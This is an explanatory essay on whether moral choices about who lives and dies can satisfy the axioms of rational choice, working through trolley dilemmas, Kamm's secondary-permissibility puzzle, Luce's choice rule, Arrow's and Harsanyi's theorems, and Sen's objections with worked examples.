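# Can moral choices about life and death satisfy the axioms of rational choice?

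## The axioms, the dilemmas and four meanings of context

Rational-choice theory, a branch of economics and philosophy, states axioms that a person's choices must satisfy to be consistent with each other. Several of these axioms share the idea that a choice between two options should depend only on those two options. Economists mostly apply the axioms to purchases and investments. Philosophers and psychologists have asked whether moral choices can satisfy them too, especially choices about who lives and who dies, where it often seems to matter what else a person could have done.

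Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, starts from a puzzle of this kind, which he credits to the philosopher Frances Kamm. A runaway trolley is about to kill five strangers. A bystander can save them only by hurling a sixth person at the trolley, which would stop it and leave him paralysed. Intuitively she may not do that, so she has to let the five die. Now suppose she could also turn the trolley onto the same man, killing him. With that option available, hurling him seems permissible, since it saves the same five people and harms him less, and turning the trolley seems wrong. A bystander who follows these judgments would refuse to hurl the man when she has two options but might hurl him when she has three, even though she never takes the third.

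Pummer (2022) writes in *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility* that most people find these verdicts plausible, but this is a philosopher's report of intuitions, not a survey result. The example doesn't depend on the contrast between death and paralysis. Pummer notes that both ways of saving the five could instead kill the man, one painfully and the other painlessly.

### The switch and footbridge cases

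The puzzle combines two older dilemmas. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley case in 1967, with a driver at the controls. Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander and named it the trolley problem. In the switch case, the bystander can divert the trolley from a track with five people on it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, there is no side track, and the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the person.

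The number of deaths does not explain the difference. In *Trolley problems in context*, Shallow, Iliev and Medin (2011) asked students at Northwestern University to rate either diverting the trolley, which killed two people, or pushing the large man, which killed one. Of the 42 students who judged the switch, 79 per cent approved of the action, compared with 26 per cent of the 43 who judged the push. One common explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm used as a means to a good end (the large man's body stops the trolley) as worse than harm that is a side effect.

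Some people will divert but will not push, although both acts sacrifice one life to save five. Whether these choices are inconsistent in the sense of rational-choice theory depends on what the axioms require.

### Choosing from a menu

The menu, S, is the set of options available in a choice. A choice function, C, assigns to each menu the set of options in it that the chooser has not ruled out, written C(S). In a moral setting, one can read C(S) as the set of permissible options. C(S) may contain several options, but it may not be empty. That restriction already has some moral content, because it excludes predicaments in which everything a person could do is wrong.

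Two conditions link choices from different menus. Let S be a subset of T, so that S is the smaller menu.

Contraction consistency: if x is in C(T) and x belongs to S, then x is in C(S).

Expansion consistency: if x and y are both in C(S), then x is in C(T) exactly when y is in C(T).

Under the first condition, an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options disappear. Under the second, two options that are both acceptable in a small menu stand or fall together in a larger one. The technical literature calls them properties α and β. (Some authors use "expansion consistency" for a different condition, property γ, on which an option chosen from each of two menus must also be chosen from the two combined.)

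The bystander's verdicts break contraction consistency. When her menu T is {do nothing, turn, hurl}, hurling is in C(T), but when turning is removed, hurling is no longer permissible. Her verdicts may also break expansion consistency. Most people who permit turning when the menu is {do nothing, turn} also permit doing nothing. When hurling is added, turning becomes impermissible. If doing nothing is still permissible, then two options that were both permissible in the small menu now differ in permissibility. Someone could avoid this second violation by holding that the bystander must hurl the man when all three options are available, but the first violation would remain.

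These conditions rely on the idea of a ranking. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the chooser ranks one at least as high as the other. It is transitive if, whenever x ranks at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, x also ranks at least as high as z. Either property can fail when lives are at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the death of two particular acquaintances or of one particular friend. She may not have thought about it enough, in which case reflection would fill the gap. Or she may have no common basis for comparing the losses, in which case no amount of reflection would help. Transitivity fails for a rescuer who would save Ann over Ben, Ben over Carl and Carl over Ann. The rescuer can choose between any two of them but has no best option when all three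 are drowning.

Someone who always picks the top of a complete and transitive ranking obeys both consistency conditions. The converse also holds. Suppose a person's choices from every menu obey both conditions, and say that x ranks at least as high as y whenever x is in C({x, y}). The ranking is complete because C({x, y}) cannot be empty. To show that it is transitive, let x rank at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. If y is in C({x, y, z}), then y is in C({x, y}) by contraction consistency. Since x is also in C({x, y}), expansion consistency implies that x is in C({x, y, z}). If z is in C({x, y, z}), the same argument shows that y is too, and therefore x. Something must be chosen from {x, y, z}, so x is in C({x, y, z}) in every case. By contraction consistency, x is then in C({x, z}), which means that x ranks at least as high as z.

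So the two conditions together, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference, amount to having one ranking and choosing from the top of it. The trolley puzzle casts doubt on whether moral choices work this way. If a bystander will not hurl the man when she could do nothing, she ranks doing nothing strictly above hurling him. Hurling him then cannot be at the top of any menu that includes doing nothing, wherever she ranks turning the trolley.

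A further axiom, independence, covers options with uncertain results. If a chooser prefers lottery L to lottery M, she must also prefer a mixture of L with any third lottery N to a mixture of M with N in the same proportions. For example, a rescuer might prefer saving three people for certain to an 80 per cent chance of saving four. She must then also prefer a 25 per cent chance of saving the three to a 20 per cent chance of saving the four, because the second pair of options is the first pair with each option mixed with a 75 per cent chance of saving nobody.

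### When choices are probabilistic

People do not always answer the same dilemma in the same way, and different people answer it differently, so experimenters mostly work with frequencies. Write P(a; S) for the probability that a chooser takes a from menu S, or for the share of a group that does. In the 1950s the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that each option carries a positive weight v, and that

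P(a; S) = v(a) / (sum of v(b) over all options b in S).

If a and b are both on the menu S, their probabilities have the same denominator, so P(a; S) / P(b; S) = v(a) / v(b). The odds between a and b therefore don't depend on what else is available.

Regularity, a condition strictly weaker than Luce's rule, requires only that adding options never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. Formally, if a is in S and S is a subset of T, then P(a; T) is at most P(a; S). Luce's rule implies regularity because a new option adds to the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged.

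Suppose 200 coastguard dispatchers must each decide where to send a single helicopter. The north boat carries five adults and the south boat three children, and anyone the helicopter does not reach will drown. The weights are 3 for north and 1 for south. A third boat then comes within reach. The figures are invented.

| Third boat | North | South | Third | North to south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 50 | – | 3 to 1 |
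| Three other children, Luce's rule with weight 1 | 120 | 40 | 40 | 3 to 1 |
| Three other children, taking support only from the south boat | 150 | 25 | 25 | 6 to 1 |
| Two children, otherwise like the south boat | 125 | 70 | 5 | about 1.8 to 1 |

In the second row, the third boat takes dispatchers from the other two in proportion to their original shares, as Luce's rule requires. The third row violates Luce's rule but satisfies regularity, because neither original boat gains dispatchers. Psychologists call this pattern a similarity effect. In the last row, the third boat is a decoy that is clearly worse than the south boat, and adding it raises the number of dispatchers who choose the south boat from 50 to 70. This attraction effect violates both regularity and Luce's rule.

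Every dispatcher behind the third row could have a fixed, consistent ranking: 150 care most about numbers, 50 care most about children, and those 50 divide between two boats of children. Because a group of consistent people can easily violate Luce's rule, a shift in the odds within a group is weak evidence that anyone in it is inconsistent. Such a group cannot violate regularity, ties aside, because when each person keeps to one ranking, a new option can only take supporters away from the old ones. At least 20 dispatchers in the last row must have ranked north above south before the decoy appeared and south above north afterwards, or have been indifferent throughout. A rise in an option's share is therefore much stronger evidence of inconsistency, provided that the groups facing the two menus are comparable.

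Luce called his axiom "a canon of probabilistic rationality", and *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) shows in what sense he was right. His original model gives every option some chance, including options that are plainly worse than another on the menu (someone always flies to the boat with two children). The paper drops that assumption but keeps his central axiom. Under this axiom, the probability of choosing *a* from a large menu equals the probability of choosing from it any option that is also on a smaller menu containing *a*, times the probability of choosing *a* from the smaller menu. The paper proves that choices obey this axiom exactly when the options with any chance of being chosen satisfy the weak axiom, so that they are the top of some ranking, and the chooser breaks ties among them with fixed odds.

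### Two conditions with the same name

If a person always chooses exactly one option, the weak axiom requires that adding or removing options she does not choose must not change her choice. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, for one person. The same name is often used for Luce's fixed odds and for the economist Kenneth Arrow's condition on voting, though Arrow's condition is different.

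Arrow's condition governs rules that turn many people's rankings into one ranking for the group. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* states it, the group's comparison of any two alternatives must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Suppose five doctors rank patients A, B and C for one donated liver, with two points for a first place and one for a second. Three doctors rank them A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. Those two doctors then learn something discouraging about C and change their ranking to B, A, C. A now wins, 8 to 7, so the points rule violates Arrow's condition, because no doctor has changed her ranking of A relative to B.

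In Arrow's condition, the same three patients stay on the list while people's rankings of them change. Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, describes election spoilers in the same terms, with B beating C when all voters rank A low and losing to C when some of them rank A high. The condition on a single chooser instead holds one person's values fixed while the menu grows or shrinks. Arrow added to the confusion between the two conditions by illustrating his own with an example about removing a candidate. His theorem is that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable demands, which gives no reason to think that one person's moral choices must be inconsistent. From here on, IIA means the condition on one chooser.

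### Four things called context

When people say that moral judgment depends on context, they may have any of four things in mind, and the axioms treat them differently.

Sometimes "context" means the menu, the set of available options, as in the trolley puzzle. Contraction and expansion consistency forbid definite choices from depending on the menu in this way, and Luce's rule and regularity restrict how choice probabilities can depend on it.

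Context can also mean how the options are described. Diverting a trolley from five people onto one saves five lives and kills one person, and an experimenter can emphasize either outcome. Shallow and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved of intervening more when the wording emphasized the lives saved than when it emphasized the lives lost. This shift violates description invariance, which requires the same options to be ranked the same way however they are worded. Contraction consistency does not apply, because the set of options has not changed.

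Context can also mean the way a question is asked. An experimenter can have people choose an act, rate each act on a scale, or state how many lives would have to be at stake before two acts seemed equally good, which is known as matching. Procedure invariance requires all three methods to give the same ranking. Some findings involve both the way of asking and the menu. People in one experiment put a higher price on a dictionary of 10,000 words in very good condition than on one of 20,000 words in fair condition when they saw only one of them, and reversed the order when they saw both. Seeing both enlarges the set in view, but people were pricing the dictionaries rather than choosing between them, so the axioms about choice do not apply directly. Nor do they apply directly to much of the trolley research, which collects ratings of approval.

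Description and procedure invariance seldom appear in formal lists of axioms because they are implicit in the notation. C(S) depends only on the set S, so it cannot represent how the options were worded or how the question was asked.

The fourth meaning of context is the circumstances of the case: who is in danger, who consented, who caused the threat, and whether the harm is a means or a side effect. The axioms allow choices to depend on these. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) uses a dilemma about ending a war. If country A bombs no civilians, six million soldiers will die. If it kills four million civilians, the enemy will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. Between these extremes, every four civilians killed spare about six soldiers. On their account, a person ranks the possible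 outcomes to fit the situation, and if the civilians had supported the war, their lives would probably weigh less in the ranking. Someone who would bomb more heavily in that war than in one the civilians opposed has a different ranking for each situation, which violates no axiom. Choices could be inconsistent only within one situation, as the numbers at stake vary. Guzmán and colleagues tested for this with GARP, which checks whether a series of choices could all come from maximising a single ranking.

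By the same reasoning, people who divert the trolley but refuse to push do not violate the axioms. Diverting and pushing are different acts, and a person who ranks diverting above doing nothing, and doing nothing above pushing, has a complete and transitive ranking of the three. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they do, may think it a bad ranking, but that is a moral objection that the axioms of rational choice do not support.

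The trolley puzzle is harder to classify. It looks like a case of menu dependence, since the bystander's view of hurling changes when turning becomes possible. A defender of her verdicts can reply that the possibility of turning is one of the circumstances, so hurling a man whom one could otherwise have killed permissibly is a different act from hurling a man who was in no danger. If so, the two menus do not share the option of hurling, and she has not violated contraction consistency. But if every change in the menu made every option new, no two menus would share an option, and contraction consistency would forbid nothing.

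## The case that moral choices should not depend on irrelevant features

Each of the bystander's verdicts in the trolley puzzle seems right on its own, but defenders of the axioms think she must give up at least one. They argue first from what makes an act right, and then from what happens when a person's choices change with the available options.

### An act's own features

Suppose an act is right or wrong because of what it does, to whom and by what means. An option that nobody takes does nothing to anyone, so it cannot change how two other acts compare. The wording of a question cannot change the comparison either, since the same people live and die however an experimenter describes the outcomes.

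Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, makes this idea precise, although he doubts that it is true. On what he calls the Internal Aspects View, the goodness of an outcome depends only on features internal to that outcome. In principle, one could score each outcome by itself, and A would be better than B exactly when A had the higher score. Transitivity follows because "higher than" is transitive for numbers. IIA also follows, because a third outcome does not affect the score of A or B.

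A pair of cases in Unger's *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) shows how hard the idea is to resist. An empty trolley is rolling towards six people, and the agent has four options. She can do nothing. She can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill three people. She can send a second trolley into it, which will kill the second trolley's two passengers. Or she can use a remote control to start the roller skates of a very heavy man, who will roll into the trolley's path and stop it with his body. She chooses the last option, and Unger reports that most people approve. When he removes the two middle options, neither of which she chose, most people call the same act terribly wrong. But he says that when people see the two cases side by side, everyone agrees that her conduct is morally the same in both, and he finds it "absolutely absurd" to think otherwise.

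Unger reported informal responses. A later experimental test, *When killing the heavy man seems right*, found no significant effect with his original materials but found one with adapted materials.

Invariance requires the same verdict in both cases, but it doesn't determine which verdict is correct. Unger thinks sending the skater is right in both. In his view, people who have only two options see the runaway trolley as a problem for the six and the skater as a man outside it, and the extra options free them from dividing people up this way. He also considers the opposite diagnosis, that the extra options disorient people and make them forget how wrong it is to harm an innocent man.

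Temkin thinks that many people assess outcomes in a way the Internal Aspects View does not allow, because different factors matter to them in different comparisons. His best-known example starts with a life that contains two years of torture and 15 mosquito bites a month. If the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts much longer, the life seems worse. Enough changes of this kind lead to a very long life with 16 mosquito bites a month and no torture. Each step seemed to make the life worse, yet most people would prefer the last life to the first. If all these judgments are correct, "better than" is not transitive. Temkin now concludes only that at least one of several very plausible claims must be false, and that transitivity might be the false one. Horta disagrees with him in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*, arguing that an outcome's value does not depend on what it is compared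 with.

Comparing acts also does not determine which of them are permissible. Suppose each option is scored by the number of people it saves, and a rescuer may choose any option that saves at most one person fewer than the best. If her only options are saving three people and saving four, both are permissible. If she can also save five, saving four is still permissible but saving three is not. This violates expansion consistency, although no score has changed. The argument from an act's own features therefore yields both axioms only if the permissible options are always the best ones.

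### One ranking behind every choice

If a person's choices obey both consistency conditions, the ranking they reveal is complete and transitive, and she always chooses an available option that it ranks highest. Dean gives a short proof in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*.

Suppose that x is in C(A). For any other option y in A, contraction consistency implies that x is in C({x, y}), so x ranks at least as high as y. Every option she may choose from A is therefore top-ranked in A. Now suppose that x ranks at least as high as everything in A. C(A) is never empty, so it contains some option y, and contraction consistency implies that y is in C({x, y}). Since x is also in C({x, y}), expansion consistency implies that x is in C(A). She may therefore choose any top-ranked option in A.

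Conversely, suppose a person always chooses from the top of a complete and transitive ranking. An option at the top of a large menu is also at the top of any smaller menu that is drawn from it and includes that option, so the person's choices satisfy contraction consistency. Two options that share the top of a small menu are tied, so any larger menu that includes them has both at the top or neither, and the choices satisfy expansion consistency.

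Choices therefore satisfy both conditions exactly when they maximise a single ranking. Schenone (2023), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, credits the result to the economists Kenneth Arrow (1959) and Amartya Sen (1971). If the number of options is finite, the ranking can also be turned into scores. Dean adds the options one at a time, giving each new option the same score as any option it ties with, or otherwise a score between those of its nearest neighbours, or above or below all the existing scores if it ranks first or last. The Internal Aspects View derives consistent choices from scores, and the theorem shows that scores can also be derived from consistent choices.

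A single ranking makes choosing easier. If a committee with one donated liver and twenty patients has such a ranking, it can compare two patients, set aside the lower-ranked one, compare the other with a third, and finish after nineteen comparisons. Temkin points out that people reason like this all the time and the method relies on transitivity. If the presence of a third patient could reverse the comparison between the first two, the committee might already have set aside the patient it ought to choose. It would have to consider all twenty at once, and start again if a twenty-first arrived.

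This makes a ranking useful, but it doesn't show that a moral ranking exists. Because the theorem is an equivalence, someone who is sure of the bystander's verdicts can take it as a proof that no single ranking of the options matches what the bystander ought to do.

### Whoever controls the menu

A chooser who violates the axioms is also easy to steer. When only two boats are in reach, a coastguard dispatcher swayed by the decoy flies north and saves the five adults, while the three children in the south boat drown. If a third boat carrying two children is also in reach, she flies south instead and saves the three children, and the five adults drown, even though she never flies to the third boat.

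Now suppose the third boat is just out of range, and a mechanic can bring it into range by fitting a spare fuel tank. The two children on it will drown either way. But if he fits the tank, the five adults will drown instead of the three children in the south boat. He decides who dies by choosing whether to give the dispatcher an option he knows she will not use.

Even if the mechanic has no such plan, and fits or forgets the tank for other reasons, the lives of eight people still depend on equipment that makes no difference to whether she can reach them, which would be hard to explain to their relatives.

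If a chooser always picks exactly one option and violates the axioms, others can change her choice by adding options she does not take. She must pick some option x from a large menu but a different option from a smaller menu that contains x, so anyone who adds the missing options to the smaller menu moves her to x. Unger does not make this argument, but his cases fit it. Someone who follows the majority's verdicts will let the six die if the two middle options are locked, but will kill the skater if an engineer unlocks them.

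This argument is easy to confuse with the money pump, an older argument that economists use against cyclic preferences, like those of the rescuer who would save Ann over Ben, Ben over Carl and Carl over Ann. Suppose he is about to save Carl and will pay a small fee to switch to anyone he prefers. He pays once to switch to Ben, again to switch to Ann, and a third time to switch back to Carl, so he ends up where he started with less money.

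Nobody can pump the dispatcher in this way. In pairs, she chooses the north boat over the south boat, and either of them over the third. These choices form a ranking, so if someone offered her one swap at a time, she would move to the north boat and stay there. She departs from the ranking only when all three boats are available. In a similar example from Schenone, a shopper's choices from pairs of fruits put apples first and dates last, but the shopper will take either apples or dates when all four fruits are available. Schenone splits the weak axiom into two conditions. The first requires choices from pairs to form a ranking, and the second requires choices from larger menus to follow it. The dispatcher satisfies the first condition but violates the second.

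The losses also fall on different people. The rescuer in the money pump loses his own money, whereas the dispatcher loses nothing and other people drown. That makes steering the more serious worry in moral cases, where a chooser might be willing to accept a personal loss to act rightly.

How much the steering argument proves depends on the option added. A boat with two children on it is no reason to prefer three children to five adults, so the dispatcher has made a mistake. Kamm's puzzle is less clear. Whoever makes it possible to turn the trolley onto the sixth man decides whether the bystander hurls him, but a defender of her verdicts will say that this person has also changed what the man can reasonably object to. People often change what others ought to do by changing the facts. If someone moves four of the five off the main track, the bystander should no longer turn the trolley, and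 nobody would call her irrational for responding to that change. The argument works only if the new option is irrelevant, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

### Impartiality and Harsanyi's theorem

An impartial judge gives equal weight to the interests of everyone affected and no weight to anything else. An option that isn't chosen neither helps nor harms anyone, so she has no reason to consider it. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi gave impartiality a mathematical form. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains his results in terms of what is good for people.

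One of these results uses an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone affected. In the trolley puzzle, she might be any of the five on the track or the sixth man. Her chance of dying is five in six if the bystander does nothing and one in six if the bystander turns the trolley. If the bystander hurls the sixth man, the observer has a one in six chance of being paralysed and no chance of dying. An observer who would rather be paralysed than dead prefers hurling to turning, and turning to doing nothing. Her chances under each option do not depend on which other options are available, so neither does her ranking. But she also prefers hurling the man when the only alternative is to do nothing, which most people reject.

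Harsanyi's aggregation theorem needs no such observer. It concerns prospects, which are possible outcomes together with their probabilities, and it makes three assumptions:

- How good prospects are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, independence and a condition called continuity. This makes it possible to assign utilities to outcomes so that a better prospect always has a higher average utility, weighted by probability.
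- How good prospects are morally satisfies the same axioms.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. This is the ex-ante Pareto principle.

Given these assumptions, moral value is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with a positive weight for each person:

moral value = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

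The reasoning is short when there are only two people. Ann and Bob are both badly injured, and on each person's scale death counts as 0 and full recovery as 1. Ann might also survive paralysed, with a utility of 0.6. That means it would be exactly as good for her as a 60 per cent chance of recovery and a 40 per cent chance of death. For Bob, the corresponding utility is 0.8. On the moral scale, 0 is the death of both and 1 is the recovery of both. (The figures are invented.)

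Suppose a coin toss decides what happens to Ann and Bob. In one version, both survive paralysed if it lands heads and both die if it lands tails. In the other, only Ann survives, paralysed, if it lands heads, and only Bob survives, paralysed, if it lands tails. Each of them faces the same chances in both versions, so by the Pareto principle the two tosses are equally good. The value of both surviving paralysed therefore equals the value of Ann alone surviving paralysed plus the value of Bob alone surviving paralysed.

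If Bob dies in any case, moral value has to follow what is good for Ann, so her surviving paralysed is worth 0.6 times as much as her recovering fully. Let w be the moral value of Ann alone recovering and v the moral value of Bob alone recovering. Both surviving paralysed is then worth 0.6w + 0.8v.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk need a further principle, impartiality, to show that the weights w and v are equal. Under this principle, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If recovery would leave Ann and Bob equally well off, and death is equally bad for both, then w and v are each one half and the outcome is worth 0.7. In a rescue where everyone has the same amount to lose, the sum is higher if the greater number are saved.

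A version of the result still holds if people or groups fall slightly short of the assumptions. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if a group's utility function violates the Pareto conditions by at most a fixed amount, it lies within half that amount of a weighted sum. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, drop the completeness assumption for individuals and represent each person by a set of utility functions. Using a Pareto principle designed for people who sometimes reserve judgment, they still obtain a weighted sum for each combination of those functions.

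A more famous objection is that the theorem adds up utilities, which may not measure well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount Sen's criticism that Harsanyi's theorems had little to do with utilitarianism, despite Harsanyi's claim to have given it a new foundation. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that Sen has a point. Suppose that a person's utility is the square root of her well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with ten units and another with none have about 3.2. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but the equal distribution ranks higher under the theorem. To derive utilitarianism, one must also assume that utility rises in a straight line with well-being.

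The argument for invariance rests on disputed assumptions. The theorem assumes that moral evaluation is complete and transitive, so it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that there is a single moral ranking. It also assumes independence, which some, such as the economist Peter Diamond, have rejected. Under the Pareto principle, diverting a trolley and pushing a man are equally good if they would leave the same people alive and equally well off, regardless of how that outcome comes about. Someone can accept this and still believe that pushing is wrong, because the theorem ranks prospects by how good they are and doesn't imply that one must always bring about the best.

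### Consistency is not saving the most lives

Contraction and expansion consistency are much weaker than Harsanyi's assumptions. Neither condition refers to lives, and a person can satisfy both while letting many people die. Suppose a bystander follows the rule "never push anyone, and otherwise save the most". Five people will die if she does nothing, and one will die if she diverts the trolley or pushes someone into its path.

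| Menu | Choice under the rule |
|---|---|
| Do nothing, divert | Divert |
| Do nothing, push | Do nothing |
| Divert, push | Divert |
| Do nothing, divert, push | Divert |

The rule works for any menu. She can rank every option that involves no pushing above every option that does, and within each group rank the options by how few people die. (If every option involves pushing, she cannot follow the rule to the letter, so she picks the one with the fewest deaths.) This ranking is complete and transitive, and she always chooses from the top of it, so she satisfies both conditions. She would satisfy them even if a million people were on the track, and someone who always chose the option with the most deaths would satisfy them too.

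The table's first two rows are the switch and footbridge cases, and the last row shows that the usual verdicts on them are consistent when all three acts are possible. The bystander in Kamm's puzzle would also have been consistent if she had refused in both cases to hurl the man.

An absolute ban on pushing conflicts with one of the axioms for risky options. Continuity requires that if diverting is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than pushing, then some gamble between diverting and pushing is better than doing nothing. Someone who would let five people die to avoid even the smallest chance of pushing a man violates continuity. She could satisfy it by treating a push as equally bad as a thousand deaths, but then she would have to push if enough lives were at stake.

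Some psychologists use "rational" in a much more demanding sense. In *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2016) gave each participant one trolley or footbridge dilemma and defined the rational choice as saving five workmen instead of one, because this maximises utility, as consequentialist theories of morality require. In a later review, *Moral Decision Making*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) trace the theory of rational choice back to Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher who held that the right act produces the greatest happiness. They regard people's different answers to the switch and footbridge cases as a puzzle for that theory, because both cases offer the same outcomes.

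The objection is that "utility" means two different things here. For Bentham, it was an amount of happiness. In the theory of choice, utilities are numbers that represent how a person ranks her options, whatever she cares about. If diverting has a utility of 3 for her, doing nothing 2 and pushing 1, she maximises utility by refusing to push. A critic who calls her irrational must also assume that only the number of deaths matters, which is a moral claim she may reject.

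Kusev and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to dilemmas that state only some of the consequences. If two wordings describe the same options, a person whose answer changes between them violates description invariance, whichever answer saves more lives. But a participant who judges one dilemma and refuses to sacrifice the one person has made only one choice from one menu, which cannot violate contraction or expansion consistency.

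## The case that permissibility depends on the available options

Amartya Sen argued that a person's choices, even from several menus, cannot by themselves show that she is inconsistent. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or the norms she accepts.

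His best-known example, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss at length, concerns a dinner guest and a fruit basket. If the basket contains one apple, she politely takes nothing. If it contains two, she takes one. Let x be taking nothing, y taking one of the apples and z taking the other:

C({x, y}) = {x}

C({x, y, z}) = {y}

This pair of choices violates contraction consistency, because y is acceptable in the larger menu but not in the smaller one. Yet there is nothing wrong with the reasoning of a guest who likes apples but does not take the last one.

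The same pattern can occur when lives are at stake. Suppose two passengers are still on a sinking ship. One of them stays behind if the lifeboat has one seat left, but takes a seat if it has two. Few people would tell her to make these choices consistent.

Unlike two statements, taking an apple and leaving an apple can conflict only relative to some aim. If the guest wanted to eat as much fruit as possible, leaving the single apple would be a mistake. Conversely, the bystander who always picks the option with the most deaths is consistent, but she fails every time if she is trying to save people.

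The available options can also give a person information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Similarly, a passer-by might be about to run into a burning house to rescue a child when a neighbour offers her breathing apparatus that she doesn't know how to use. The offer makes her realise that the smoke is poisonous, so she stays outside. Her choices violate contraction consistency, although her values have not changed. A defender of the axioms can reply that they apply only while a person's beliefs stay the same. That reply doesn't work for the apple example, because the guest learns nothing about the first apple by seeing a second.

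Sen took the argument further in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she would not rush to take it herself. She cares about how she gets the chair as well as about having it. Sen also distinguished two meanings of "choosing the best". An optimal option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, while a maximal option has no better alternative on the menu. If some options cannot be compared, a menu may have maximal options but no optimal one.

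Bossert and Suzumura accept Sen's criticism but think a modified version of the standard theory can accommodate it. They represent a norm as a list of pairs (S, w), each of which rules out choosing w from S. The chooser takes the highest-ranked option that the norm does not rule out. If the list is empty, this is the standard theory. For the apples, the list has one entry, ({x, y}, y), and a single ranking that puts taking an apple above taking nothing then explains both of the guest's choices.

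The model requires only that a norm leave at least one option open in every menu, so a long enough list of prohibitions can explain any choices. It can rule out everything the person did not choose from each menu and treat all the options as tied. The coastguard dispatcher who flies south only when the decoy boat is in reach could claim to follow a norm against flying north then, but there is no good reason for such a norm. Bossert and Suzumura say they are not recommending every norm their model can express. Defending a choice about lives in this way requires a moral reason for the norm, and the reasons differ from case to case.

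### An empty side track

Shallow and colleagues describe a version of the switch case that John Mikhail, a legal scholar, proposed in 2009. It has two side tracks, one with a person on it and one empty. Diverting the trolley onto the person becomes wrong when the bystander could divert it onto the empty track instead.

S = {do nothing, divert onto the one}, and C(S) = {do nothing, divert onto the one}

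T = {do nothing, divert onto the one, divert onto the empty track}, and C(T) = {divert onto the empty track}

These verdicts violate neither condition. Contraction consistency applies only to options that are permissible in T and also belong to S, and there are none. Expansion consistency requires doing nothing and diverting onto the one to stand or fall together in T, and they fall together. A ranking with the empty track at the top and the other two options tied below it produces both sets of verdicts. (Someone who thinks that the bystander must divert the trolley in S can rank that option above doing nothing, and her verdicts will also be consistent.)

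The result depends on whether the bystander may still let the five die when she could save them without making anyone worse off. If she may, expansion consistency fails, but hardly anyone believes that letting them die would be permissible in that case.

If she kills the person on the side track anyway, he has an obvious complaint, since she could have saved the five without hurting him. Pummer expresses this as a condition he calls Necessity, which a harm fails if another option would achieve the same good with less harm, unless that other option does too much harm for the good it achieves. A utilitarian reaches the same verdict by counting deaths. Here, what the bystander may do depends on her other options only in the way that being the tallest person in a room depends on who else is there, because the comparison between any two options stays the same.

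One could also deny that the empty track affects whether a bystander may divert the trolley onto the one person. Some philosophers think a bystander may never turn a trolley onto an innocent person, and Kamm examines recent objections of this kind in *The Trolley Problem and Aggression*. If these philosophers are right, C(S) contains only doing nothing, C(T) still contains only the empty track, and the verdicts are again consistent.

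### A lesser harm to the same person

Kamm's puzzle is a more serious problem for the axioms. In it, a bystander may hurl the sixth man only if she could also turn the trolley onto him. Kamm calls hurling him "secondarily permissible". Under her principle, as Pummer quotes it, we may do something that would be wrong if it were the only option "as a substitute for what we may permissibly do and could do", provided that this is in the best interests of the person who will suffer the harm.

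S = {do nothing, hurl}, and C(S) = {do nothing}

T = {do nothing, turn, hurl}, and C(T) = {do nothing, hurl}

These verdicts violate contraction consistency. In the empty-track case, a new option made an old one wrong by being better. Here, adding the option of turning makes hurling permissible, even though doing nothing, which ruled out hurling before, is still available. The verdicts on pairs of options do not form a ranking either. Doing nothing beats hurling, and hurling would beat turning if the bystander could not do nothing, but turning and doing nothing are tied.

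Kamm describes hurling as a substitute for something permissible, but turning the trolley is wrong when both are possible. One might say instead that hurling is permissible because turning would have been permissible if hurling had been impossible. Graham rejected this in an earlier paper with an example that Pummer repeats. Suppose both ways of saving the five use the man's body to stop the trolley, one killing him and the other paralysing him. He would agree to die if there were no other way to save them, but he agrees to nothing else. Killing him would have been permissible if it had been the only option, and paralysing him harms him less, but it doesn't follow that the bystander may paralyse him against his will.

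Graham's own proposal, in Pummer's simplified version, adds to Necessity a condition called Proportionality. Under Proportionality, a harm must not be too large for the good it achieves, and the limit is stricter when the harm is a means than when it is a side effect. Turning the trolley satisfies this condition, but hurling the man does not. On this proposal, hurling him is still permissible if another option would achieve the same good, harm him more and satisfy Proportionality. When turning the trolley is such an option, it fails Necessity, because hurling him saves the same five people with less harm.

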